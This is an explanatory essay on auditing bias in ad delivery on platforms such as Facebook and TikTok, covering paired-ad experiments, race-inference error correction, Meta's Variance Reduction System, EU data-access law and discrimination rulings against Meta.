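Ali and colleagues argue that the pairing also equalises competition, since both ads face the same rivals. That is nearly right, but the same rivals can affect the two ads differently. Suppose other advertisers score 2 cents in half the openings in women's feeds and almost nothing anywhere else. A test ad that scores 3 cents for everybody wins every opening, while one that scores 1 cent loses half the openings in women's feeds. With equal numbers of men and women online, the first ad's audience is 50% male and the second's is 67% male, although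 the platform predicted no difference between men and women for either ad.

This effect cannot explain who saw the job ads. If women cost more to reach, men should make up at least as large a share of each audience as they do of the people online. The cashier ads' audience was only 15% male, and it is hard to believe that 85% of the voters using Facebook that day were women.

Viewers' clicks could also cause such gaps, but the audiences for the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads were skewed from the start. In a further test, the researchers ran both ads for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the gender mix of the two audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

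The researchers also ran ads with pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but could still be read by software. When the target was all US users, the ads with hidden "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for the hidden "feminine" ones. People couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions to them can't explain the difference. This supports the researchers' conclusion that Facebook classified ads automatically, though its software may still have relied on what men and women had clicked in the past. A paired-ad test shows that a platform delivered two ads differently, but not whether it did so because of each person's own record or because of their group.

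A company might also defend such a gap by saying that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* addresses this by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different existing workforces. For example, two firms might hire delivery drivers with the same licence, but one has mostly male drivers and the other mostly female drivers. Any difference in how many men and women hold the licence affects both ads equally, so it cancels out when the ads are compared. If the first firm's ad still reaches relatively more men, the platform is reproducing the firms' current workforces. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) write in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that the earlier study demonstrated that qualifications could not explain the bias in job ads. Men might still prefer one firm to the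 other for reasons unrelated to qualifications.

Ordinary advertisers' tests also produce uneven audiences. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Meta staff, examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which an advertiser compares versions of a campaign on separate, randomly assigned sets of users. Across 86 characteristics of the people who saw each version, 22% of the differences between versions were larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For gender, 0.2 standard deviations is roughly the difference between an audience that is 45% male and one that is 55% male.

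Many of those advertisers had also varied the budget or targeting, so the content did not cause all of the divergence. The team found no imbalance in 20 tests whose versions had closely matched settings, including where the ads appeared. That doesn't contradict the 2019 results, because 20 tests is a small sample and two photos of the same shoe would give the system much less basis for showing them to different groups than job ads for lumberjacks and cashiers would.

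### When auditors have to guess race or gender

Facebook did not report the race of an ad's audience, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's report by region to estimate how many of each had seen the ad. They had to ignore the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside these regions. For housing ads, they also ran each ad to a second list with the regions reversed, so that a local preference for cheap houses would not look like a racial difference. The share of Black people in the housing ads' audiences ranged from 51% to over 72%.

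Only a few US states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and the errors make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose an auditor builds equal lists of "Black" and "white" users, and 20% of the people on each list belong to the other group. An ad reaches 6% of Black users and 4% of white users, so its true audience is 60% Black. By the auditor's labels, it reaches 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 4% = 5.6% of the first list and 4.4% of the second, and its audience looks 56% Black. If a second ad has the opposite pattern, its audience looks 44% Black instead of 40%. In general, with an error rate of e on both lists:

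Measured difference between the ads = (1 − 2e) × true difference

Here the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12. Without a correction, the auditor would need about 2.8 times as many viewers to detect it with the same confidence.

Imana and colleagues show that uncorrected errors in inferring people's race can lead auditors to miss real skew, particularly when an ad reaches few people or the skew is small. To correct for this, they measure the error rate in data that records people's race, then estimate how those errors carry over from the target list to the people who saw the ad. In simulated campaigns, the corrected test detected skew that the uncorrected one missed. Panels largely avoid this problem because members report their own details.

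Platforms sometimes have no demographic label for a user. Google, for example, sorts the people who see search ads into male, female and unknown. If 40% of a campaign's impressions go to unknown users and men receive 55% of the rest, men's true share could be anywhere from 33% to 73%. Unknown users also complicated Corpus and Koenecke's attempt to correct the skew in the US state agency's small-business campaign. Running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget, would have left out unknown users, because Google offers no way to target them directly. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary.

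In January and February 2025 the researchers tried a budget split that included users whose gender Google listed as unknown. It reduced both the skew and the extra cost of targeting by gender. But the result is based on Google's labels, and the researchers could not tell from the campaign how many of the unknown users were women.

### Testing Meta's own remedy

Advertisers can correct only their own campaigns, but Meta uses its Variance Reduction System to try to correct delivery within its platform. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it had launched the system in the US for housing ads, under its settlement with the Justice Department, and would extend it to job and credit ads. Meta (2023) also acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even when the advertiser had not targeted by age or gender.

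The system works while an ad is running:

1. It measures the mix of people who have seen the ad, using the gender they gave Meta and a race estimated from surname and postcode.
2. It compares that mix with the one in the eligible audience.
3. When the next eligible person's feed has room for an ad, a model decides whether showing it to them would probably narrow the gap.
4. The system raises or lowers the ad's bid in that auction accordingly.

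The model receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the gap, but never the person's race or gender. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required a gender gap of no more than 10% for 91.7% of ads, and an estimated race gap of no more than 10% for 81%. Errors in the race estimates can make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If there were two groups and Meta labelled 80% of each correctly, a measured gap of 10% would mean a true gap of about 17%.

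In their external evaluation of the system, Imana and colleagues reversed the paired-ad test by keeping the ad the same and changing how Meta delivered it. Advertisers must declare housing ads, which switches the system on, so the researchers could not run a housing ad without it. Instead, they ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services twice each, once with a false housing label. They did this 36 times, spending up to $20 on each ad. They targeted the two copies at separate lists of people so that the copies would not bid against each other. Competition could therefore have differed slightly between copies, and the researchers repeated each test on three sets of lists.

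The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 tests of race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. Gender gaps were already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was little to correct.

These figures are partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible audience's past impressions, so they estimated the baseline from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were therefore bound to look close to the baseline. But the estimate, 45% male and 42% Black, is almost the same as the make-up of the accounts Meta matched to the lists, so the error is probably small.

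On average, the system also cut the number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, the gap narrowed while fewer people in both groups saw the ad. When the researchers instead split the budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the ads generally reached more people in every group than they did with Meta's system.

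The settlement's rules have other weaknesses. They count impressions rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets, so the exempt ads could account for most of the impressions. In a sample of political ads that the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% of ads accounted for 79% of the impressions.

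The system seems to reduce skew much less outside housing. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without a label, 55–60% Black when the researchers declared it a job or credit ad, and 43–44% Black with the housing label. That comparison rests on one ad and three sets of lists. Still, it would be a mistake in a panel study to treat all US job ads after 2023 as corrected for skew.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Corpus and Koenecke, in a paper published that month, describe the system as operating. Meta still requires advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads and forbids targeting them by gender, according to its guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, but the guide does not mention the system. Anyone with an advertising account could investigate by repeating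 the paired test. If the hair-product ad now reaches the same audience with and without the housing label, Meta has probably switched off or weakened the system.

### One ad and a whole feed

The ads in that evaluation averaged about 1,500 impressions each, on lists of 30,000 people. Even if every impression had gone to a different person, about 95% of each list would not have seen the ad, and the report on the ad didn't cover the other ads in anyone's feed. A test ad shows how the platform distributes one message from one advertiser with $20 to spend, whereas a person's exposure to gambling ads depends on dozens of bookmakers, each with its own budget, customer lists and timing.

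Researchers also tend to choose ads that they expect to show a skew, which helps them detect a mechanism but not estimate how common it is. Ali and colleagues warn that their results describe only their own ads, not job or housing ads in general. University researchers also cannot run some kinds of ad, such as real investment scams, to find out who receives them.

Test ads are most useful after a panel has found a difference between groups. If older members of a panel see more clickbait among ads targeted at all adults, researchers could write a harmless ad in the style of clickbait, pair it with a plain ad for the same website, and target both at all adults. If the clickbait ad reached an older audience than the plain one, that would show that ad delivery can produce such a gap, but not how much of the panel's gap came from delivery.

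### Accounts without a past

Automated accounts let researchers see a whole feed and control who appears to be reading it. Software scrolls, watches and likes according to a script, so two accounts can behave the same way and differ only in, say, their stated age. This removes differences in how men and women use an app, which complicate every panel comparison.

For *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 56 such accounts on TikTok in March and April 2026 and recorded 80,169 videos, of which 24,255 were ads. In the first of two studies, 32 accounts either only scrolled or also liked, commented on or shared some of the videos. Ads made up 29.4% of the videos overall and as much as 37.6% for accounts that liked or shared. Commenting had no such effect. The share of ads also rose as accounts spent longer on the app. So if one group on a panel likes more posts than another,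 it may see more ads of every kind for that reason alone.

The second study varied the phone, age and first name across 24 accounts, using the phone as a stand-in for income. The phones were an $80 Pixel 3a, a $499 Pixel 8 and a $924 Galaxy S26+. Accounts on the most expensive phone saw the smallest share of ads, and those on the cheapest saw the largest discounts.

These phones differ in age as well as price, and the most expensive has a different maker. TikTok also lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone. The discounts could therefore reflect shops' choices, TikTok's predictions or both, and neither the automated accounts' feeds nor a panel's data can show which.

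For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one account for a minor and one for an adult. They gave both accounts in a pair the same interests, gender and location, and ran them for ten days. Using AI models to classify the 7,095 recorded videos, they found 1,346 that contained advertising. These were ads that TikTok was paid to promote, commercial posts that creators had labelled, and commercial posts without a label.

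The minors saw few of the paid ads, and those they saw did not follow their interests. EU law bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and on this evidence TikTok complied. But the other commercial posts did follow the minors' interests, five to eight times as strongly as paid ads followed the adults'. TikTok's recommendation system, not its ad auction, chooses those posts. The legal definition of an advertisement excludes them because it covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. An audit that collects only posts with a "Sponsored" label would also miss most of them.

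Both studies used few accounts. Six accounts can show that something happens but not how often, because the hundreds of ads in one account's feed all depend on the same early choices by the algorithm. Sabri's team ran two copies of every account to see how much a feed could change by chance alone.

The larger problem is that the accounts have no history. Those in the phone study lasted three or four days and interacted with videos at random. They had no friends, had bought nothing and had never visited a shop's website. Advertisers who upload lists of their customers will never reach such an account, and on the Northeastern panel about a quarter of the ads came from advertisers who used lists or similar custom audiences. A real gambler's feed may consist largely of ads shown because of years of betting.

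The platform may also fail to register an automated account's demographic details. TikTok doesn't ask new users for their gender, so the researchers could only suggest it by naming one account Emily and another Jacob. If both accounts were shown the same ads, that might mean that TikTok doesn't use gender to choose ads, or that it hadn't inferred that Emily was a woman. Automated accounts are a good way to test how a platform responds to a known signal, such as a like or a date of birth, but they are poor evidence of what women or unemployed people actually see.

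### Records that would separate the causes

The platform itself has the information that all these methods try to reconstruct. For a single ad, a table of a few records for each group would go a long way. Here is an invented one for the electricians' course:

| Record | Men | Women | Ratio | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users eligible to see the ad | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | The advertiser's targeting |
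| Openings for an ad, per eligible user | 60 | 50 | 1.2 | Time spent on the app |
| Openings in which the ad entered the auction | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | The platform's first selection of ads |
| Auctions won | 2% | 1.25% | 1.6 | The platform's scores and rival bids |
| Impressions per user | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | All of the above |

The last row is the product of the first four. Men saw the ad at three times the rate women did, and no single cause accounts for most of the difference. The third row matters because Meta discards most candidate ads before the auction begins, so an ad can fail to reach someone without entering the auction.

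Splitting the fourth row between the platform's predictions and competition requires the auction scores. The platform could rerun the women's auctions with the estimated action rates it gave to men, leaving rivals' scores unchanged. If women's win rate rose from 1.25% to 1.6%, the predictions would account for a ratio of 1.28 and competition for the remaining ratio of 1.25. The split can depend on which factor the platform changes first, so it should publish the results for both orders.

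Even the scores would not fully separate the platform's influence from that of its users, because they depend partly on what people clicked before. Repeating the replay without each person's clicks on similar ads in the model's inputs would give some idea of how much their own behaviour contributed. The records should also break each gender down by age, so that a difference between age groups is not mistaken for one between men and women.

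For US housing ads, an outside reviewer has received a small part of this data. Imana and colleagues list what Meta supplied every four months for each ad with at least 300 impressions: the eligible audience's recent impressions by group, the ad's own impressions by group, and the gap between them. The reviewer could use these figures to measure a gap in delivery but not to explain it, because they did not include scores or costs. All the figures came from Meta, and the reviewer bought no test ads to check them. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists five of the reviewer's reports, from June 2023 to October 2024. Imana and colleagues suggest also giving auditors privacy-protected access to the scores.

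### What EU law makes available

The EU's Digital Services Act provides two sources of such data. Article 39 requires very large platforms and search engines to keep public ad libraries, which must list each ad until a year after it last ran. Each entry must give the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for it, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria (including those used to exclude people) and the total number of people reached. The libraries must also include commercial posts that creators have declared, but they omit undeclared ones, which matched the minors' interests most closely in Solarova's study.

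The libraries therefore cover the advertiser's side fairly well but contain very little about delivery. The law requires the number of people reached in each country within the groups that the advertiser targeted. If an advertiser targets everyone, the law does not require a breakdown by age and gender, although Meta's library gives one. The libraries contain no data on auctions, scores or losing bids. Meta also stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025, citing a separate EU law, so researchers cannot repeat the study of the 2024 European elections with new ads from Facebook or Instagram.

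Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that a platform does not publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. These include risks to minors and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The European Commission's detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025. They give examples of data that researchers may request, including individual users' exposure to content, ad targeting data, advertising prices and the results of platforms' own A/B tests.

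In principle, a research team could ask for most of the electricians' table. The team would have to show that the request was necessary and proportionate and that it could keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and it would very likely object to sharing its estimated action rates on those grounds. Counts of eligible users, openings, auctions and impressions by group reveal much less about how the models work, and researchers could still use them to separate targeting and time on the app from everything that happens afterwards.

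## From a difference in exposure to a judgement of harm

Even complete auction records could not show whether a gap in exposure harms anyone. On the Australian panel, men saw alcohol ads at 2.19 times the rate women did, and gambling ads at 2.25 times. Yet Chen and colleagues call the gambling pattern inappropriate and attribute the alcohol pattern to audience interest. The ratios are almost the same, so the size of the gap cannot explain the different judgements.

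### Two judgements and their premises

The first version of the paper defines two kinds of harm. Opportunity exclusion means that some groups systematically see fewer ads that could change their lives for the better, and the study tests for it with education and careers ads. Inappropriate targeting means that vulnerable people see a disproportionate number of ads that may harm or exploit them, and the study tests for it with gambling, alcohol and political ads.

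Each judgement depends on four premises:

| Premise about | Opportunity exclusion | Inappropriate targeting |
|---|---|---|
| The ads | They help people who see them | They harm people who see them |
| The group | Its members need the opportunity or have a right to it | Its members are easier to harm than other people |
| The gap | It costs people real chances | It causes real extra harm |
| Responsibility | Someone should have shown them more of these ads | Someone should have shown them fewer |

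A panel measures the gap, but evidence for most of this has to come from elsewhere.

Whether a difference in exposure to political ads counts as harm depends on what the ads are assumed to do. Chen and colleagues count them as risky because they may give some groups more than their share of persuasion. Job-seekers saw them at 1.84 times the rate of full-time workers, and Chen and colleagues worry that people out of work may be especially sensitive to policy promises. But an ad about a party's plans for unemployment benefits could be useful to someone who lives on them. If political ads are mainly information, the same data are evidence that women were excluded, since they saw the ads at about 60% of men's rate.

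The premise about the group is also only approximate, because vulnerability varies a lot within any group. Most job-seekers do not have a gambling problem, and some well-paid full-time workers do. Participants answered questions about their jobs and education but not about gambling. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the characteristics of the highly exposed groups match known risk factors for gambling harm. That is a reason for concern about the groups, but it doesn't show which members are at risk or whether those members saw the ads.

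Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends on the number of ads as well as the ratio. For someone active every week, the published averages work out as follows:

| Ads | Groups compared | Ads a week | Extra ads a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Job-seekers and full-time workers | 1.40 and 0.38 | 53 |
| Gambling | Men and women | 0.58 and 0.30 | 15 |
| Alcohol | Men and women | 1.02 and 0.47 | 29 |

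Men saw about twice as many extra alcohol ads as extra gambling ads, although the rate ratio for alcohol was slightly lower. These figures cover only Facebook on a computer, so the real numbers are probably higher. Nobody can tell from the panel whether 53 extra gambling ads a year is a lot, because that depends on how much each ad changes what people bet, and the study did not measure betting.

### Why alcohol and gambling got different verdicts

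A regulator with time for only one investigation would have good reason to choose gambling ads over alcohol ads. Job-seekers and early school-leavers saw gambling ads at well over twice the rate of their reference groups. Exposure to alcohol ads showed no such pattern, but varied with gender and age, as Chen and colleagues say drinking does. A person without a wage can also less easily afford to lose $100, so a gambling ad may do more damage in a job-seeker's feed than in a full-time worker's.

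But interest could also explain the gap between men and women in gambling ads, because men are keener than women on sports betting. The different verdict therefore depends on the socioeconomic results. The two highest ratios come from only 34 job-seekers and 45 early school-leavers. Ratios were also about 2 for the 41 people who were out of work and not looking for a job, and for five of the income brackets, but the income ratios did not rise as income fell.

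The paper also gives no figures on how much men and women drink. Such figures would not show that the ads were harmless, since advertising may be one reason men drink more, and men are more likely than women to drink heavily. Chen and colleagues treat ad exposure that matches drinking habits as reassuring for alcohol, but exposure that matches risk factors as alarming for gambling, even though being male could count as a risk factor in both.

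A deeper problem is that interest and vulnerability often go together, and for addictive products, strong interest can be what makes someone vulnerable. Suppose two men click on every ad for a bottle shop. One buys a case of wine each Christmas, and the other is trying to stop drinking. A system that predicts clicks will classify both as interested and may send them the same ads.

The lack of a socioeconomic pattern for alcohol is also less certain than it looks, because the published table lists only significant results. The intervals for men imply that the alcohol estimates were about 10% more precise than the gambling ones. If the same was true for job-seekers, they had to see alcohol ads at about twice full-time workers' rate for the difference to be significant, so a ratio of 1.8 would have been left out of the table. The evidence on education is somewhat better, since raw exposure to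 alcohol ads was broadly similar across education levels.

The distinction is therefore a reasonable guide to what to investigate first, but it does not show that the alcohol ads were harmless. It also does not show that anyone aimed gambling ads at poorer people, despite the name "inappropriate targeting". In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues write of "heightened exposure" to gambling ads among vulnerable groups, a phrase that fits the evidence better.

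A future panel could test the premise about vulnerability directly by asking members, when they join, to fill in the short questionnaires that doctors and researchers already use to screen for problem gambling and drinking. If people with high scores saw several times as many gambling or alcohol ads as people with low scores, that would be a stronger reason for concern than any comparison of men with women.

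### Equal exposure to a harmful ad

Closing a gap does not necessarily reduce harm. At the published averages, 100 men and 100 women would see 88 gambling ads a week between them, 58 for the men and 30 for the women. There are several ways to make the numbers equal:

| Change | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 30 | 88 |
| Show women as many as men | 58 | 58 | 116 |
| Share the same total equally | 44 | 44 | 88 |
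| Show men as few as women | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Each of the last three rows has a ratio of 1, but one of them has almost twice as many gambling ads as another.

This matters for Chen and colleagues' proposal to extend Meta's Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees housing ads, to gambling and political ads. The system is designed to match an ad's audience to the mix of eligible users, so it would mostly move gambling ads from men to women. That could reduce harm if the worst effects fall on people who see a great many ads, or increase it if the first few ads do most to draw new people into betting. The system adjusts for gender and estimated race, not employment, so it would do little about the extra ads that job-seekers see.

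The paper's other suggestion, a limit on how often anyone sees gambling ads, suits a harmful category better because it reduces total exposure. An audit that reports only ratios could not be used to distinguish the two remedies.

### What an even spread of opportunities leaves out

When ads offer opportunities, showing them to two groups at the same rate (a ratio of 1) may be unfair if one group needs them more. Job-seekers saw education and careers ads at 1.49 times the rate of full-time workers. If job-seekers were five times as likely to need a new job, they would have received only about 30% as many of these ads as full-time workers, relative to need. On the other hand, few people would say that a platform wrongs retired people by showing them fewer job ads.

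Delivery systems predict who will respond to an ad, and people who need the ad may be unlikely to respond. For example, a 40-year-old who has given up on getting a degree might benefit from an ad for a cheap evening course but be unlikely to click on it.

An even spread of ads across groups can also hide differences in quality. The Australian study counts all education ads alike and does not analyse race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines both race and quality by comparing ads for public and for-profit colleges in the US. Earlier research had found that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often, and earn less, than comparable students elsewhere.

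The researchers looked for pairs of colleges that offered roughly the same opportunity but had students of very different racial makeup. All the colleges offered part-time online degrees, and most accepted the majority of applicants. The researchers paired Strayer University, a for-profit whose students are 79% Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. They expected that if Meta's system had learned from past recruitment, it would show Strayer's ad to relatively more Black people.

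They ran each pair of ads at the same time for 24 hours, with $50 for each ad, between April 2023 and April 2024. The audience was a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. As in the 2019 tests, the researchers worked out viewers' race from their location and repeated each test with the locations reversed. The tests came in three sets:

- With plain pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit's ad reached a larger Black share than the public college's in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. In one test of Strayer, it was 7 percentage points.
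- With ads the colleges had really used, which showed students' faces, the differences grew and were significant for all three pairs. One test of Strayer gave 11 points.
- For three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, the Black share was again higher than for the public colleges, significantly so for two. DeVry's audience was 52% Black and Colorado State's was 44%.

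These gaps are modest compared with those for job ads. DeVry's audience had 1.08 Black viewers for every white one, and Colorado State's had 0.79, so the ratio was about 1.4 times as high for DeVry. The colleges in a pair also differed in more than quality. Imana and colleagues point out that people may have known one college's name better or had relatives who went there. The tests also did not measure whether viewers enrolled.

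Still, the result weakens any claim that an even spread of education ads rules out exclusion. Here is an invented month of college ads:

| | Public | For-profit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads per Black user | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ads per white user | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An audit that counts all college ads together could find no gap even if Black users saw a third fewer ads for public colleges and 50% more for for-profit ones. These users could be missing good opportunities and receiving too many bad ones at the same time. To detect this, researchers would need to record panel members' race and sort the colleges by price, graduation rate or graduates' earnings.

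### What the law asks

Courts and equality bodies do not ask simply whether a gap is harmful. Three kinds of claim have come up in cases about Meta's ads:

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Must the company have meant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | The company treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait | Generally yes |
| Disparate impact (in Europe, indirect discrimination) | A practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, and the company cannot justify it | No |
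| Deceptive trade practice | The company misdescribed its service or left out something important | Not under the Washington, D.C. provisions in the case below |

Imana and colleagues chose disparate impact as their standard because it concerns outcomes. Once someone has shown a large enough difference, the platform must explain and justify it. That suits outsiders, who cannot see how the system works.

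In a 2025 order, a D.C. court explained that a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must identify a specific practice and connect it to the disparity. A panel's rate ratio alone does not establish that causal link, but a paired-ad test comes much closer.

#### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, had brought the complaint with the campaign group Global Witness. The evidence came from real job ads that Global Witness had placed in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% for jobs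 such as preschool teacher.

Those figures created a presumption of discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it. MediaLaws reports that the company accepted that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs but did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The Institute did not need to find that anyone at Meta wanted to keep women from seeing the ads for mechanics' jobs. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

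Meta's algorithm learns partly from what people click on, so users may have contributed to the gap in exposure. Meta was still responsible, because it ran the system and could have corrected it.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in a decision of 10 October 2025. The complaint came from French women's groups and Global Witness, which had run its test ads in France too. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

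#### College ads in Washington

Within a year, the college research became the basis of a lawsuit by the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), filed in February, alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users. The complaint claims both kinds of harm, because Black users lose information about public colleges and receive ads for colleges that often leave students with heavy debts.

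The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, dated 24 July 2025, rejected Meta's request to throw the case out and let every claim go ahead. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish whether Meta's system discriminates, but it does show which arguments are enough for a case to proceed.

Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because other companies had made the ads. The judge replied that the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads, not from what the colleges said in them. By the same reasoning, a US claim about who receives gambling ads might survive even though a claim about their content would fail.

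Meta tells users that it shows them relevant and valuable ads. In its consumer-protection claim, the Equal Rights Center says this is misleading if race partly decides which ads users see. Under the provisions it relies on, the group does not have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled.

Meta also objected that the complaint did not include the number of Black users in the District, if any, who had received the for-profit colleges' ads. The D.C. Superior Court left this question for later. The question is fair because the researchers tested a handful of ads on voters in North Carolina. A panel of people in Washington could help answer it by counting the college ads that Black and white members received.

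#### Can audience interest excuse a gap?

A platform can say that it gives people what they are likely to want, much as Chen and colleagues say about alcohol ads. Brody (2025), who led the legal team that developed the college case, responds in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* by citing two Supreme Court cases about segregated trains. The court held in 1941 and 1950 that low average demand from Black passengers did not justify refusing equal service to any one of them. Brody argues that Meta likewise cannot withhold an opportunity from individuals because other people of their race have shown less interest.

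The comparison is strongest when a system judges people by their group, and weaker when someone receives fewer college ads because they have ignored the last twenty. It is also weakened by the fact that a train passenger asks for a seat, but nobody asks for a particular ad, and that both Black and white users saw the ads for every college in the tests. The argument would also count against a platform that showed job-seekers fewer betting ads to protect them, since it too would be judging individuals by their group. Limiting betting ads for everyone, or for people who ask for a limit, would avoid this problem.

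According to Brody, Meta also says that any discrepancies even out at scale. Test ads cannot settle this, because each covers one message for a day, but a large panel could if it recorded all the college ads its members saw over several months. The Northeastern panel had only 32 Black members, too few to measure a ratio of 1.4 with much confidence.

The Australian gambling results would be harder to take to court. Discrimination law usually covers sex and race, but seldom unemployment or leaving school early. The gap between men and women therefore fits the law better than the gap that most worries Chen and colleagues. Governments can still use gambling rules to address the extra ads shown to job-seekers, because limiting advertising does not require proof of discrimination.
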